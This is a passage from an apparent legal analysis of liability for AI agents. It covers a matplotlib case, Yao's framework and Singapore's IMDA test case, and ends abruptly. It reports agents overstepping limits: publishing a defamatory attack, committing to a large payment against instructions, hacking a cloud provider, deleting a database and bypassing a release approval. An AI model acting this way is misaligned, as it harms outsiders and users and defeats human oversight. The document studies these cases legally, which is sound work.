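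Each "no" matters to a different claim. The holder's lack of intent makes it hard to accuse PocketOS or Priya of deliberate wrongdoing, but someone could still claim they were careless with their tokens. If Priya had no right to delete records, the wholesaler may have a complaint against her, regardless of what the customers can claim. Amazon's refusal may give Amazon a claim, but it would not help a shopper who received the wrong kettle.

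The credential is still a sensible place to start an inquiry. Its holder usually knows who created it, what it was for and where it was stored, and can often cancel it. For someone who has lost money and knows nothing about the agent, the holder may be the only party they can identify. A court could reasonably expect the holder to explain how the agent came to use the credential. PocketOS could do so, and its explanation involves both Railway's design and its own storage of the token.

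The Ninth Circuit's answer, that "the user" accesses the system, assumes that the same person holds the account and gives the instruction. That was true of Amazon's customers. In the shared channel, Priya held the credential and Marco gave the instruction, so either could count as the user. If the agent runs on the delivery firm's servers, the firm is a third candidate, because its own computer would then be contacting the wholesaler's database directly. The absence of such a direct connection was central to Perplexity's defence.

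## An agent that published an attack on a programmer: broad instructions and independent action

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent used accounts that its operator had set up for it. The operator later said they had given the agent a broad goal and left the rest to it. If so, the main question is whether someone who gives an agent a broad goal is responsible for the methods it chooses.

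### The rejected code and the published attack

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that poor code from AI tools was straining the volunteers who review submissions. The project therefore required every submission to involve a human who understood the change.

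The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, the program that Shapira and colleagues used in their experiment. It submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster. According to Willison (2026), the change responded to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh explains that he had written up the task for new programmers to practise on, and that doing so took him longer than making the change himself would have. He closed the agent's request. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code anyway.

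The agent replied with a link to a post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI and blamed his decision on insecurity and fear of competition. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". It later apologised, but the attack stayed online.

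About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. That suggests the post did some harm to his reputation. But a defamation claim would probably have to rest on the invented details, because American law generally protects opinions, such as calling someone insecure.

### What the operator did and did not review

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They had both deployed the agent and held its credentials, and they described the project as a social experiment. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several developers. As Shambaugh points out, no single company could see everything it was doing.

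The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, respond to comments and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says that they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went out. One line of their statement, as Shambaugh quotes it, contradicts this ("I did tell it what to say or how to respond"), but the surrounding lines suggest that they left out the word "not". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it only to act more professionally.

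The agent also had standing instructions in SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The operator's published copy calls the agent a "scientific programming God". It includes the lines "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", and it encourages the agent to push back if humans or AI try to intimidate it. Nothing in the file suggests attacking anyone, and its only firm rule is not to be an "asshole" or leak private information.

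Even this file may have come from several sources. OpenClaw's default version already encourages the agent to have opinions and to edit the file. Shambaugh thinks a person wrote the misspelled lines, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while other lines look like AI writing. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" appeared in the file. They also say the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where other people's agents could have influenced it.

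| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted code and, after the rejection, linked to an attack on Shambaugh | Public record on GitHub and the agent's blog |
| The wording of the standing instructions | The operator's copy, which matches one the agent posted, except that the agent's copy lacks the last few lines |
| Nobody ordered the attack or read it in advance | The operator's statement |
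| The agent decided on the attack by itself | Shambaugh's inference, mainly from timing and style |
| Who wrote "Don't stand down" | Unknown |

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human only pretended to be an agent. The account was active for 59 hours without a break and produced two long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. This is good evidence that software wrote the text but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during those 59 hours.

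### Tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a method for dividing responsibility in cases like this one. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, as when two friends paint a house. Each intends that they paint it together, and each one's plan relies on the other's part. They adjust to each other, each keeps going as long as the other does, and both know all of this. Yao doesn't think an AI agent can be a partner in this sense, but agents imitate partners well enough that people trust them and check them less. Harm can follow when an agent's actions no longer fit the user's plan.

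Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In *pure tool use*, a person controls every step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies.

In *joint planning*, the person and the agent divide the work, usually with the person setting the goal and the agent choosing the means. Sometimes the agent recommends something and the person carries it out, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Yao compares this to a professional relying on a consultant. The program's developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation if the program presented the decisions as real and gave no warning, but the lawyers would bear most of the fault if it labelled the decisions as unverified and they didn't check.

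In *autonomous drift*, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao gives the example of an AI companion that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm. The example is based on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

To classify a harmful step, a court would look for the answers to four questions in the agent's log:

1. Did a human set a goal?
2. Do the recorded subgoals and tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
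3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects outsiders, has legal consequences or lies outside the user's ordinary environment.

If the log connects the step to a human's goal, the step belongs to joint planning, even if nobody authorised it. If there is no connection, or the agent took up a new final aim, the step is drift. The answer to question 4 determines whether the agent should have asked first, but doesn't change the category.

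Yao discusses one user at a time, but the questions also help when several people are involved. In the shared-channel example, Marco set the goal and Priya's token gave the agent permission. The delivery firm's settings, and perhaps Lena's remark, explain why the agent didn't ask for confirmation. A good log would show all of these contributions, but not each one's share of the fault.

### Contractors, detours and frolics

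When a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao applies the control test for *independent contractors*. Someone who controls how a worker does a job is normally an employer and vicariously liable for the worker's torts. Someone who orders only a result, such as a homeowner who wants a roof that doesn't leak, is usually hiring a contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Yao treats a user who asks an agent to "arrange a speaking slot" like the homeowner, and argues that liability should instead fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent powerful tools without limits.

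This comparison is imperfect because someone hurt by a careless roofer can sue the roofer, but nobody can sue an AI agent. If the user isn't liable, the victim can recover only from the developer or deployer. Courts also make exceptions to the contractor rule, such as when a customer carelessly chose an incompetent contractor. A similar exception might apply to a user who gives delicate work to an experimental agent.

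Yao applies the doctrine of *frolic and detour* to autonomous drift. If a delivery driver goes two streets out of the way to buy lunch and hits a cyclist, the employer is generally still liable, because this is a detour, a minor departure from the job. If the driver takes the van to another city to visit a friend, that is a frolic, and the employer is not liable for an accident there. Yao calls drift a "computational frolic", so the user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for designing a system that could abandon the user's plan without checking.

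Yao's question about how the harmful step connects to the goal is a workable substitute for the test of personal motives, which Cheong and colleagues think doesn't fit AI. But strict liability for the developer is only a proposal, and Yao has not yet tested the framework against court decisions.

Neither doctrine makes the user vicariously liable. Under joint planning, the user can still owe a share of the loss for their own carelessness, but Yao's account of drift shifts the whole loss to the developer. An operator accused of carelessness therefore has a strong reason to say that the agent drifted.

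### The attack, stage by stage

Yao divides the attack into three stages. In the first, the operator and the agent planned jointly, because the operator gave the agent a lawful goal and let it choose the means. In the second, the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack. Yao sees this as a shift towards drift, since neither the operator's specific instructions nor any reviewed facts supported the content. In the third, the agent published the post without asking anyone, although publication had legal consequences, and Yao asks whether the system should have required approval.

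Judged by Yao's own questions, writing the attack was probably not drift. The operator had told the agent to respond to comments and to blog about its dealings on GitHub, and Shambaugh understood the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. On that reading, the attack was an unauthorised means to the operator's goal and falls under joint planning. It was drift only if the agent had adopted a new aim, such as punishing Shambaugh. Even then, the operator may have encouraged that aim by telling the agent not to stand down.

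The other two questions are easier. The agent had permission to publish, and it crossed a high-risk boundary by publishing accusations against a real person without confirmation. Yao would judge the operator by how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they overlooked signs of trouble. The main liability may instead fall on a developer or deployer whose system could publish harmful claims without review.

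Here the operator was also the deployer, so the contractor test does not help them much. They could say that, as a user, they hadn't chosen the agent's methods, but as the deployer they had given it a blog and told it not to ask. They should probably bear most of the responsibility, especially for harm after the agent reported the bad reaction, because they then had a reason to read the post and take it down. OpenClaw's makers might bear a smaller share for distributing software that let an agent publish without review. A claim against a model developer would be difficult, because Shambaugh would first have to find out which of several models wrote the attack.

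The classification depends on a log that may no longer exist. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine, leaving its internal structure "unrecoverable". Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, but the operator could have done that and kept the records. Yao would allow a court to draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the party that controlled them. The operator might then have to prove that they had not directed the attack, which would be hard without the log.

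### The Davos sponsorship

In another case, the person who gave the broad instruction also suffered the loss. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco start-up, asked an agent one January evening to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent texted people connected with the event and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning, it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

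Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Some of that may not count as a loss, since he had wanted to attend.

This case fits Yao's framework better. Heyneman set the goal, and sponsoring an event is a recognisable way to get a speaking slot, so the sponsorship was joint planning even though he hadn't authorised it. The agent also made a large financial commitment without asking. Yao concludes that a general request for access should not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer, provider or deployer may be liable if the agent could agree to such terms without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman could bear part of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

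However, the control test applies to torts, and the organisers' claim to 24,000 francs would be a contract claim. Heyneman had not given the agent actual authority to buy a sponsorship. But if a court saw the agent as his instrument, as DeMott suggests, it might treat the agent's messages as his own and hold him to the deal. He would then have to try to recover the money from Shortwave, the company that built the agent.

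Shortwave's chief executive, Andrew Lee, told the newspaper that a user might let a bot draft any number of emails but require it to check before sending one. If Heyneman could easily have chosen such a setting and didn't, his share of the fault should be larger. If the product had no such setting, Lee's advice would help Heyneman argue that it should have had one.

### Should vague orders protect the user?

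The contractor test seems to favor users who give vague instructions. A user who specifies every step controls the work and is responsible for it, while one who types "get me in, whatever it takes" controls very little and might escape liability. Yet the second user chose to be vague, which saves them effort and puts other people at risk.

Yao replies that giving up control is a decision that the log can record. Suppose a product lets users review the agent's actions in advance, and a user knowingly switches to an autonomous mode. If this waiver is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, it may increase the user's share of responsibility under comparative fault or support a defence that the user accepted the risk. It does not excuse everything the agent does afterwards. A user who lets an agent "send replies autonomously" has not agreed to false accusations against a third person.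 Yao would still call the design defective unless it had used detailed warnings, limited permissions or a renewed check before that step.

This reply works well when a user switches off a check. MJ Rathbun's operator did something similar. The agent was reporting comments to them, and they told it to stop asking. The reply is weaker if the product never offered a check, because the log then contains a vague request but no waiver. A court would have to rely on ordinary negligence and ask whether a reasonable person would have given such a loose order to an agent with those powers.

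A waiver also binds only the person who gives it. Shambaugh had not accepted any risk, so the operator's choices should not reduce what Shambaugh recovers, though they could change how much of the damages the operator and a software provider each pay.

### Experiments on goals and explicit rules

People may also choose vague instructions because they want a dishonest result without having to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents in total, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

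The researchers randomly divided 597 people in the United States into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three delegated the reporting to a simple program. Of these three, one group wrote a rule for each number, another chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program, and the last set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95 percent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who wrote rules, 50 percent of those who chose examples and 15 percent of those who used the dial. In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way.

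The 15 percent figure depends on the researchers' decision to count every dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers that participants had the program report.

The effect was much weaker when people gave instructions in ordinary language, which is how they usually direct AI agents. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and AI assistants. They classified about 25 percent of their own instructions as asking for cheating, roughly the same rate as with explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the AI than from humans.

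Across this task and a similar one about paying tax, human assistants followed about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models followed about 60 to 95 percent. The newest of these models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

A court should therefore not assume that a vague typed request hides a bad motive. Nothing in these experiments suggests that people in the position of MJ Rathbun's operator secretly want an attack. A control that lets users demand more profit without saying how is more suspicious. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that let users easily claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction. A user who turns such a control all the way up may be indifferent to the risk, and the American Law Institute treats that indifference as relevant to the user's share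 of responsibility. The company that designed the control may deserve a share too.

### Four duties for the design of agents

Yao would hold developers to a four-part "Reasonable Agent" standard that requires them to build certain safeguards into an agent. A court could check whether the safeguards exist without judging the quality of the model's reasoning.

*Constraint verification gates* require the agent to describe any high-risk step and get approval before taking it. Yao notes that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have approval systems for technical risks, such as running commands or using the network. Legally, it matters whether these systems also require approval before the agent promises a large sum or publishes a claim about someone. Such a gate could have prevented both the sponsorship and the attack, but only if a person had read the request.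 Yao concedes that users may come to approve everything out of habit.

*Epistemic transparency* means showing sources and uncertainty whenever someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision. It would mainly help people in the position of the lawyers in *Mata*. Too many warnings could overwhelm users, though, and Yao says this still needs testing.

*Runtime grounding* means checking, during a long task, that the agent is still pursuing the user's goals. A system could do this by making permissions expire, limiting the number of tool calls or verifying sources before the agent makes a factual claim. Checking sources might have caught the invented details about Shambaugh even though the operator wasn't watching. Yao considers such checks especially important for agents like those on OpenClaw, because a single permission request at setup does little once an agent has been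 acting for days.

*Forensic logging* requires whoever controls the records to keep a tamper-evident history of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. Yao acknowledges that the party most likely to face a claim often holds the main evidence, which creates a conflict of interest. Penalties for missing records work reasonably well against an identifiable company but are of little use against someone who runs free software at home because, as Shambaugh observes, it is practically impossible to find out whose computer an OpenClaw agent is running on. He learned about MJ Rathbun's instructions only because the operator chose to come forward, and did so anonymously.

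## Singapore's test case: an assistant that hacks a cloud provider for its user

In the test case that IMDA's group of lawyers worked through in May 2026, the user tells her agent to ask first, unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to stop asking.

Alice uses an AI personal assistant that company Y sells to the public. The agent operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. She lets it open a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and credit card details. With every task, she tells the agent to get her permission before taking any sensitive or high-impact step.

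Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class. Booking opens at midnight, but Z's service is down for maintenance and the agent can't open the document. The agent writes in its reasoning that breaking into Z's servers would be a high-impact step and that it would normally consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class may soon be full. It then breaks in, causing further downtime at Z and exposing other people's documents. Some of them lose money to identity thieves. Suppose Z loses $200,000 and these people lose $100,000 in total.

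### Duty: can a company owe care to everyone?

In Singapore, a duty of care requires foreseeable harm and *proximity*, a close and direct enough relationship between the two sides. Courts can still reject the duty for policy reasons. IMDA's group generally agreed that carelessness by anyone behind the agent could foreseeably harm Z and the strangers. Proximity is harder to show because Y has had no dealings with Z or the strangers. If Y owed them a duty, it might owe one to the whole world, which courts are reluctant to accept.

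One argument for a duty is that these companies want their agents used everywhere and the public already expects them to keep fixing security flaws. Some members also argued that whoever controls where, when and how an agent runs ought to have its possible victims in mind. Such a duty would still need limits.

The argument seems stronger for Z than for the strangers. Y sold an agent that opens its users' online files, so Y could expect the agent to be on the systems of companies like Z every day. The strangers are connected to Y only because they happened to use the same cloud provider as one of Y's customers.

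### Breach: what each party could have done

If there was a duty, a court would next ask what reasonable care required. The group started from what each party controlled. The test case adds a *tooling provider*, which supplies the software that carries out the agent's clicks.

| Party | Precautions within its control | Position in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal or harmful acts; disclose where the training fails | Depends on its tests and disclosures |
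| Tooling provider | Block websites known to be harmful | Its tool worked correctly |
| Y (system provider) | Test for disobedience and illegal acts; build in approval steps; disclose remaining risks | Warned that the agent may act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Add instructions; watch the agent | Repeated her instruction with every task |
| Z | Secure its servers; perhaps keep agents out with tests that only humans can pass | Met industry standards |
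| Strangers | Choose where to store documents | Did nothing careless |

Because Y marketed the agent to the general public, the group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She could have watched the agent all night, but then using it would have saved her no effort.

In November 2026, three Singapore government agencies published advice for people like Alice. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that users should make agents pause for approval before significant actions and should not give them credit card details. Alice followed the first recommendation as well as she could in writing, but she did give her agent her card details. That lapse should matter little to Z's claim, because giving an agent card details mainly puts the user's own money at risk.

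Y's position is weaker. Alice's safeguard was an instruction that the model could fail to follow, and Y could have enforced the same rule in ordinary software, as Mattermost does with its approval button. It could, for instance, have confined the agent to the booking site and Z's normal login page until Alice approved something else. Y would reply that a general-purpose assistant is useful because it isn't limited to particular sites. IMDA's group found it hard to say how many safeguards are enough, but a court could reasonably find Y careless for this omission alone.

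### Causation and the agent's written reasoning

Z must also show that somebody's carelessness caused its loss. The best evidence available seems to be the agent's written reasoning, where the agent mentions Alice's rule and gives a reason for not following it. IMDA suggests this could clear Alice, because even if her instructions were inadequate, the agent would probably have ignored better ones.

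But the same text can also be read as showing that a gap in Alice's instruction contributed to the loss. She never said what the agent should do if she didn't answer. The agent wrote that it would have consulted her if it could have reached her, so an instruction to stop if it couldn't reach her might have prevented the loss, though few non-technical users would have thought to give one.

Both readings assume that the text reflects how the model reached its decision, which may not be true. The text is at least better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession", because this model wrote it before acting and not in answer to an angry customer. It is also good evidence that the model had Alice's instruction available when it acted, but much weaker evidence of why it broke in.

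To blame the developer, Z would have to examine how the model was trained, which some of the group's members thought nearly impossible. An expert can check ordinary code for errors, but nobody can say how many examples are enough to train a model properly, or how varied they must be.

### Remoteness: the kind of harm and the manner of harm

A careless party can escape liability if the type of harm was unforeseeable, but generally not just because the harm happened in an unforeseeable way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case that Singapore's courts follow, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, and an explosion burned him. The workers who left the lamp there could have foreseen a burn, which was enough for liability even though they could not have foreseen the explosion.

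The outcome in Alice's case depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. If the type of harm is "financial loss to another company", it was foreseeable, and the break-in was only the way it came about. If it is "loss from a criminal attack on a cloud provider", Y can argue that nobody expects this from an assistant that books restaurants. The group thought it arguable that the break-in was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation. The strangers have a further difficulty because identity thieves came between the leak and their losses.

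Some members answered that unexpected behavior is foreseeable because everyone knows agents do unexpected things. IMDA doubts that this is enough unless someone can name a specific type of harm. That seems right, since otherwise every harm would be foreseeable and the test would have no purpose.

A narrower argument may work better. IMDA describes a real agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. The PocketOS agent also got past an obstacle without asking. A company that sells agents could therefore foresee that one would get past a block when no human was available, and that this would harm whoever relied on the block. Each published incident makes it harder for the company to claim that it was surprised.

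### When everyone was careful

The group thought the break-in could have happened even if everyone in the test case had taken reasonable care. Z would then bear its own $200,000 loss, and the strangers would bear their $100,000 loss. *IMDA discussion paper explores legal responsibility for AI agents*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, confirms that such a loss currently "falls where it lands".

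Z would still lose with a complete log of the night, because negligence requires a careless person and the log would show none. Z couldn't rely on vicarious liability either, because software can't commit a tort.

Most of the group still thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. The test case may also make blameless accidents look more common than they are, since it's doubtful that Y did everything it reasonably could. But as safeguards improve, a larger share of the remaining accidents will be ones nobody could reasonably have prevented.

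### Whose knowledge counts when software trades

Some legal claims depend on what a party knew, and Z might argue that somebody behind the agent should count as knowing what it was about to do. The nearest Singapore precedent is a contract case, the Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which two programs made a series of absurd trades with no human involved.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders its market depended on. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed these orders, so over the next six days the market nearly ran out of orders. Quoine's system then flagged two traders who had borrowed the currency Ether as at risk of being unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer.

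That price came from B2C2, a trading company. When its software found too few orders to calculate a price, it used a preset price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether, about 250 times the usual rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 Bitcoin for 309 Ether, which would normally have fetched about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on *unilateral mistake*, which lets a court undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it, or in some cases should have known it and behaved unfairly. But B2C2's program could not know anything, and no one at B2C2 was watching.

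The majority looked at what the programmer knew. Both sides' programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so B2C2's offers followed from choices made by its programmer, Maxime Boonen, who was also a director of the company. The judges asked whether Boonen, at any time between writing the program and the trades, knew or should have known that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept the preset price, and meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this and upheld the trades. It also held that the two traders' mistake was about whether the exchange was working properly, not about a term of the contract.

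Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. That was easy to answer, because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority found it artificial to imagine a human reviewing trades that both sides had agreed to leave to machines.

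The majority's method may not work for AI agents. An agent can respond differently to the same input, and nobody programmed this one to break into Z's servers. If courts looked only at what the programmers knew, they would find no one who knew of the plan, and IMDA warns that companies could then escape liability because their agent had surprised them. Alice's agent also had no single programmer. Boonen wrote almost all of B2C2's software, whereas the developer, Y and Alice each shaped her agent's behaviour. In a shared channel, several colleagues might have shaped it too.

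Mance's test avoids these problems because it starts from the result. If Alice's agent had agreed to pay $5,000 for a $20 class, the organiser would have known that something was wrong, whoever had caused it. But IMDA notes that the test could make businesses less sure that their contracts will stand. It also helps only with glaring errors. If 24,000 francs was the normal price of a Davos sponsorship, the organisers had no reason to suspect that Heyneman's agent had exceeded its instructions.

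Neither approach does much for Z. Both decide whether to undo a bargain, and Z never made one with the agent.

### Disclaimers and the people they don't bind

Quoine had also posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the notice was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not done enough to draw users' attention to it.

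Y was more careful and states in its terms of use that users remain responsible for the agent's actions and that the agent may sometimes do unexpected things. If the developer has similar terms with Y, each company passes the risk to its own customer until it reaches Alice, who has no customers. She also has the least power to negotiate and probably the least understanding of the risk. A large company could insist on better terms, such as a right to reverse an agent's purchases within a week.

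Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and its consumer protection law limit some disclaimers, and Hogan Lovells expects that broad ones "may not hold up if challenged". Broad disclaimers are also poor warnings, because a user can do little with the information that agents are unpredictable. IMDA suggests that developers disclose specific weaknesses, such as gaps in how well a model follows instructions or how often it asks for confirmation. Alice might have stayed up until midnight if she had known that her agent skipped one confirmation in fifty.

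Under the doctrine of *privity*, a contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, and only they can enforce it. Z never agreed to Y's terms, so Y can't use them to block Z's claim, and Z can't use them to make Alice pay. IMDA adds that a disclaimer may affect whether Y owed a duty of care at all. That is plausible for a duty to Alice, who accepted the terms, but much less plausible for a duty to Z, which may never have seen them.

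Privity doesn't fully protect Alice, however. If Y had to compensate Z, it might cite its terms of use and ask her to reimburse it. A court would then have to decide whether a consumer who told her agent to ask first should pay $200,000 because of a sentence in those terms.

### Strict liability: paying the victims first

Strict liability would let Z recover without proving that anyone was careless. In the common law case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir's owner had to pay, despite not being at fault, after water burst out and flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of IMDA's group compared an agent that behaves unexpectedly to this case, while others hesitated to call an agent a dangerous thing. Singapore's product liability rules don't cover losses from AI, though the European Union has enacted strict liability for defective AI systems.

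The group discussed a rule that would make certain companies, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer, liable from the start. A victim could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost through contribution claims, based partly on how much control each had. Because disputes over these contributions involve complicated technical evidence and could take years, the law could name one company to pay first.

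If it named Y, Y would pay the whole $300,000 and then claim the developer's share back. If a court assigned 70 percent to Y for choosing the agent's tools and approval steps, and 30 percent to the developer for training the model, Y would recover $90,000. This split wouldn't affect Z and the strangers, who would already have been paid. Under ordinary joint and several liability, they would first have to prove that Y was at fault.

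Control is a sensible basis for these shares, for much the same reason as charging a loss to the cheapest cost avoider. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasons similarly. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that the taskforce's statement isn't law, but that English judges have adopted its earlier statements.

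Control alone can be misleading, though. The developer has the most influence over how the model behaves but doesn't know that Alice keeps her details with Z, while Alice knows this but can't change the model. A court would have to consider what each party knew as well as what it controlled. Contributors in a shared channel usually control only their own words, so their shares of responsibility should normally be small unless they knew what the agent might do with those words.

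### Objections and compromises

Some members objected that strict liability would expose companies to unlimited claims. A factory's pollution or a faulty kettle can do only certain kinds of harm, while a general-purpose agent can do many kinds to a great many people. Companies facing such claims might keep useful products off the market.

Another worry was that users would become careless if someone else always paid. The law could reduce this risk by letting the company that paid claim contribution from a careless user. Alice would probably owe little or nothing, but someone who had told the agent to get the booking "whatever it takes" might owe a substantial share.

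Members also objected that a company that tests its agents thoroughly would be treated the same as one that doesn't. Others replied that even the careful company chose to release a product it knew to be unpredictable. A careful company should also have fewer accidents to pay for, and courts could assign it a smaller share of the cost.

The group listed several compromises. They would have very different results for Alice's victims, who lost $300,000 in total:

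| Compromise | Result in the test case |
|---|---|
| Strict liability only for high-risk uses | Probably no payment, since booking a class is not a high-risk use |
| Strict liability only for agents sold to consumers | Full payment, but victims of an office agent would get nothing |
| A cap, here of $150,000 per incident | Half of the total loss |
| Strict liability only towards victims one step from the agent | $200,000 for Z, probably nothing for the strangers |
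| A presumption of fault that the company can disprove | No payment if Y proves that it took care |

A cap seems the best answer to the fear of unlimited claims, because insurers can price a known maximum and no group of victims goes without compensation. Agents are unusual in that a harmless task can lead them to break into a computer system, so limiting the rule to high-risk uses would miss such cases. A presumption of fault would help Z if the evidence were missing, but not if everyone really had been careful.

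IMDA makes no recommendation. Its group included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which could be defendants under such a rule, though members did not speak for their employers. Singapore's government has since focused on prevention and identification. In October 2026 it was studying tighter safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

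In November a member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a national registry where others could check an agent's identity and what it is allowed to do. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Jasmin Lau, the minister who replied, supported the aim but would first build on industry standards and then assess whether a registry was needed. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," Lau told Parliament, and promised that someone would always answer for them. Z could use a registry to find out whose agent had broken into its servers, but would still need a rule that made somebody pay.

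## Statutes and bills: California, the European Union and the US Congress

Legislators have started to write rules on who is liable for harm caused by AI systems, but hardly any of these rules deal with an agent that takes instructions from several people. California has removed one possible defense. The European Union holds manufacturers liable for certain kinds of loss caused by defective software, without proof of fault. Members of the US Congress have introduced many bills, most of them aimed at developers, but none has become law.

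### California: no blaming the machine

California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The word "used" extends the ban beyond the developer, the system provider and the deployer to a person who gives a shared agent a task. A credential holder who merely connected an account is a harder case. Lee, whose note the architecture firm's agent read, probably didn't use AI. The ban also seems not to cover Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, because Railway had no part in building or running the agent that deleted the database.

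So far the ban is mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this argument. The only attempt it cites is Air Canada's failed claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The bill originally contained only the ban. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that defendants may still raise any other defence, including by presenting evidence about causation or foreseeability. They may also present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The Assembly accepted the amended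 version by 78 votes to 0, as LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) shows.

The forbidden argument differs only slightly from the permitted ones. If Alice's case, in which a booking assistant hacked a cloud provider, came before a Californian court, Company Y could not deny responsibility by arguing that the agent decided to break in by itself. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, using much of the same evidence. But the foreseeability defence gets weaker with every published incident, while a defence based on the agent's autonomy would have stayed just as strong however often agents did this.

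AB 316 also conflicts with part of Yao's framework, under which a user owes nothing once an agent has abandoned the user's goal. In California, a user who relied on that alone would be making the argument the law forbids. They would instead have to show that they had taken reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm.

Because the statute creates no new duty, it doesn't specify how a court should divide a loss. The Judiciary Committee stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case. Courts still assign any percentages under ordinary comparative fault, and a negligence claim still fails if nobody was careless. The exception for other people's fault does affect the argument over shares, because it allows a deployer to blame the developer or a colleague who gave a bad instruction. The text doesn't similarly allow the deployer to blame the agent.

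### The EU: manufacturers pay without fault

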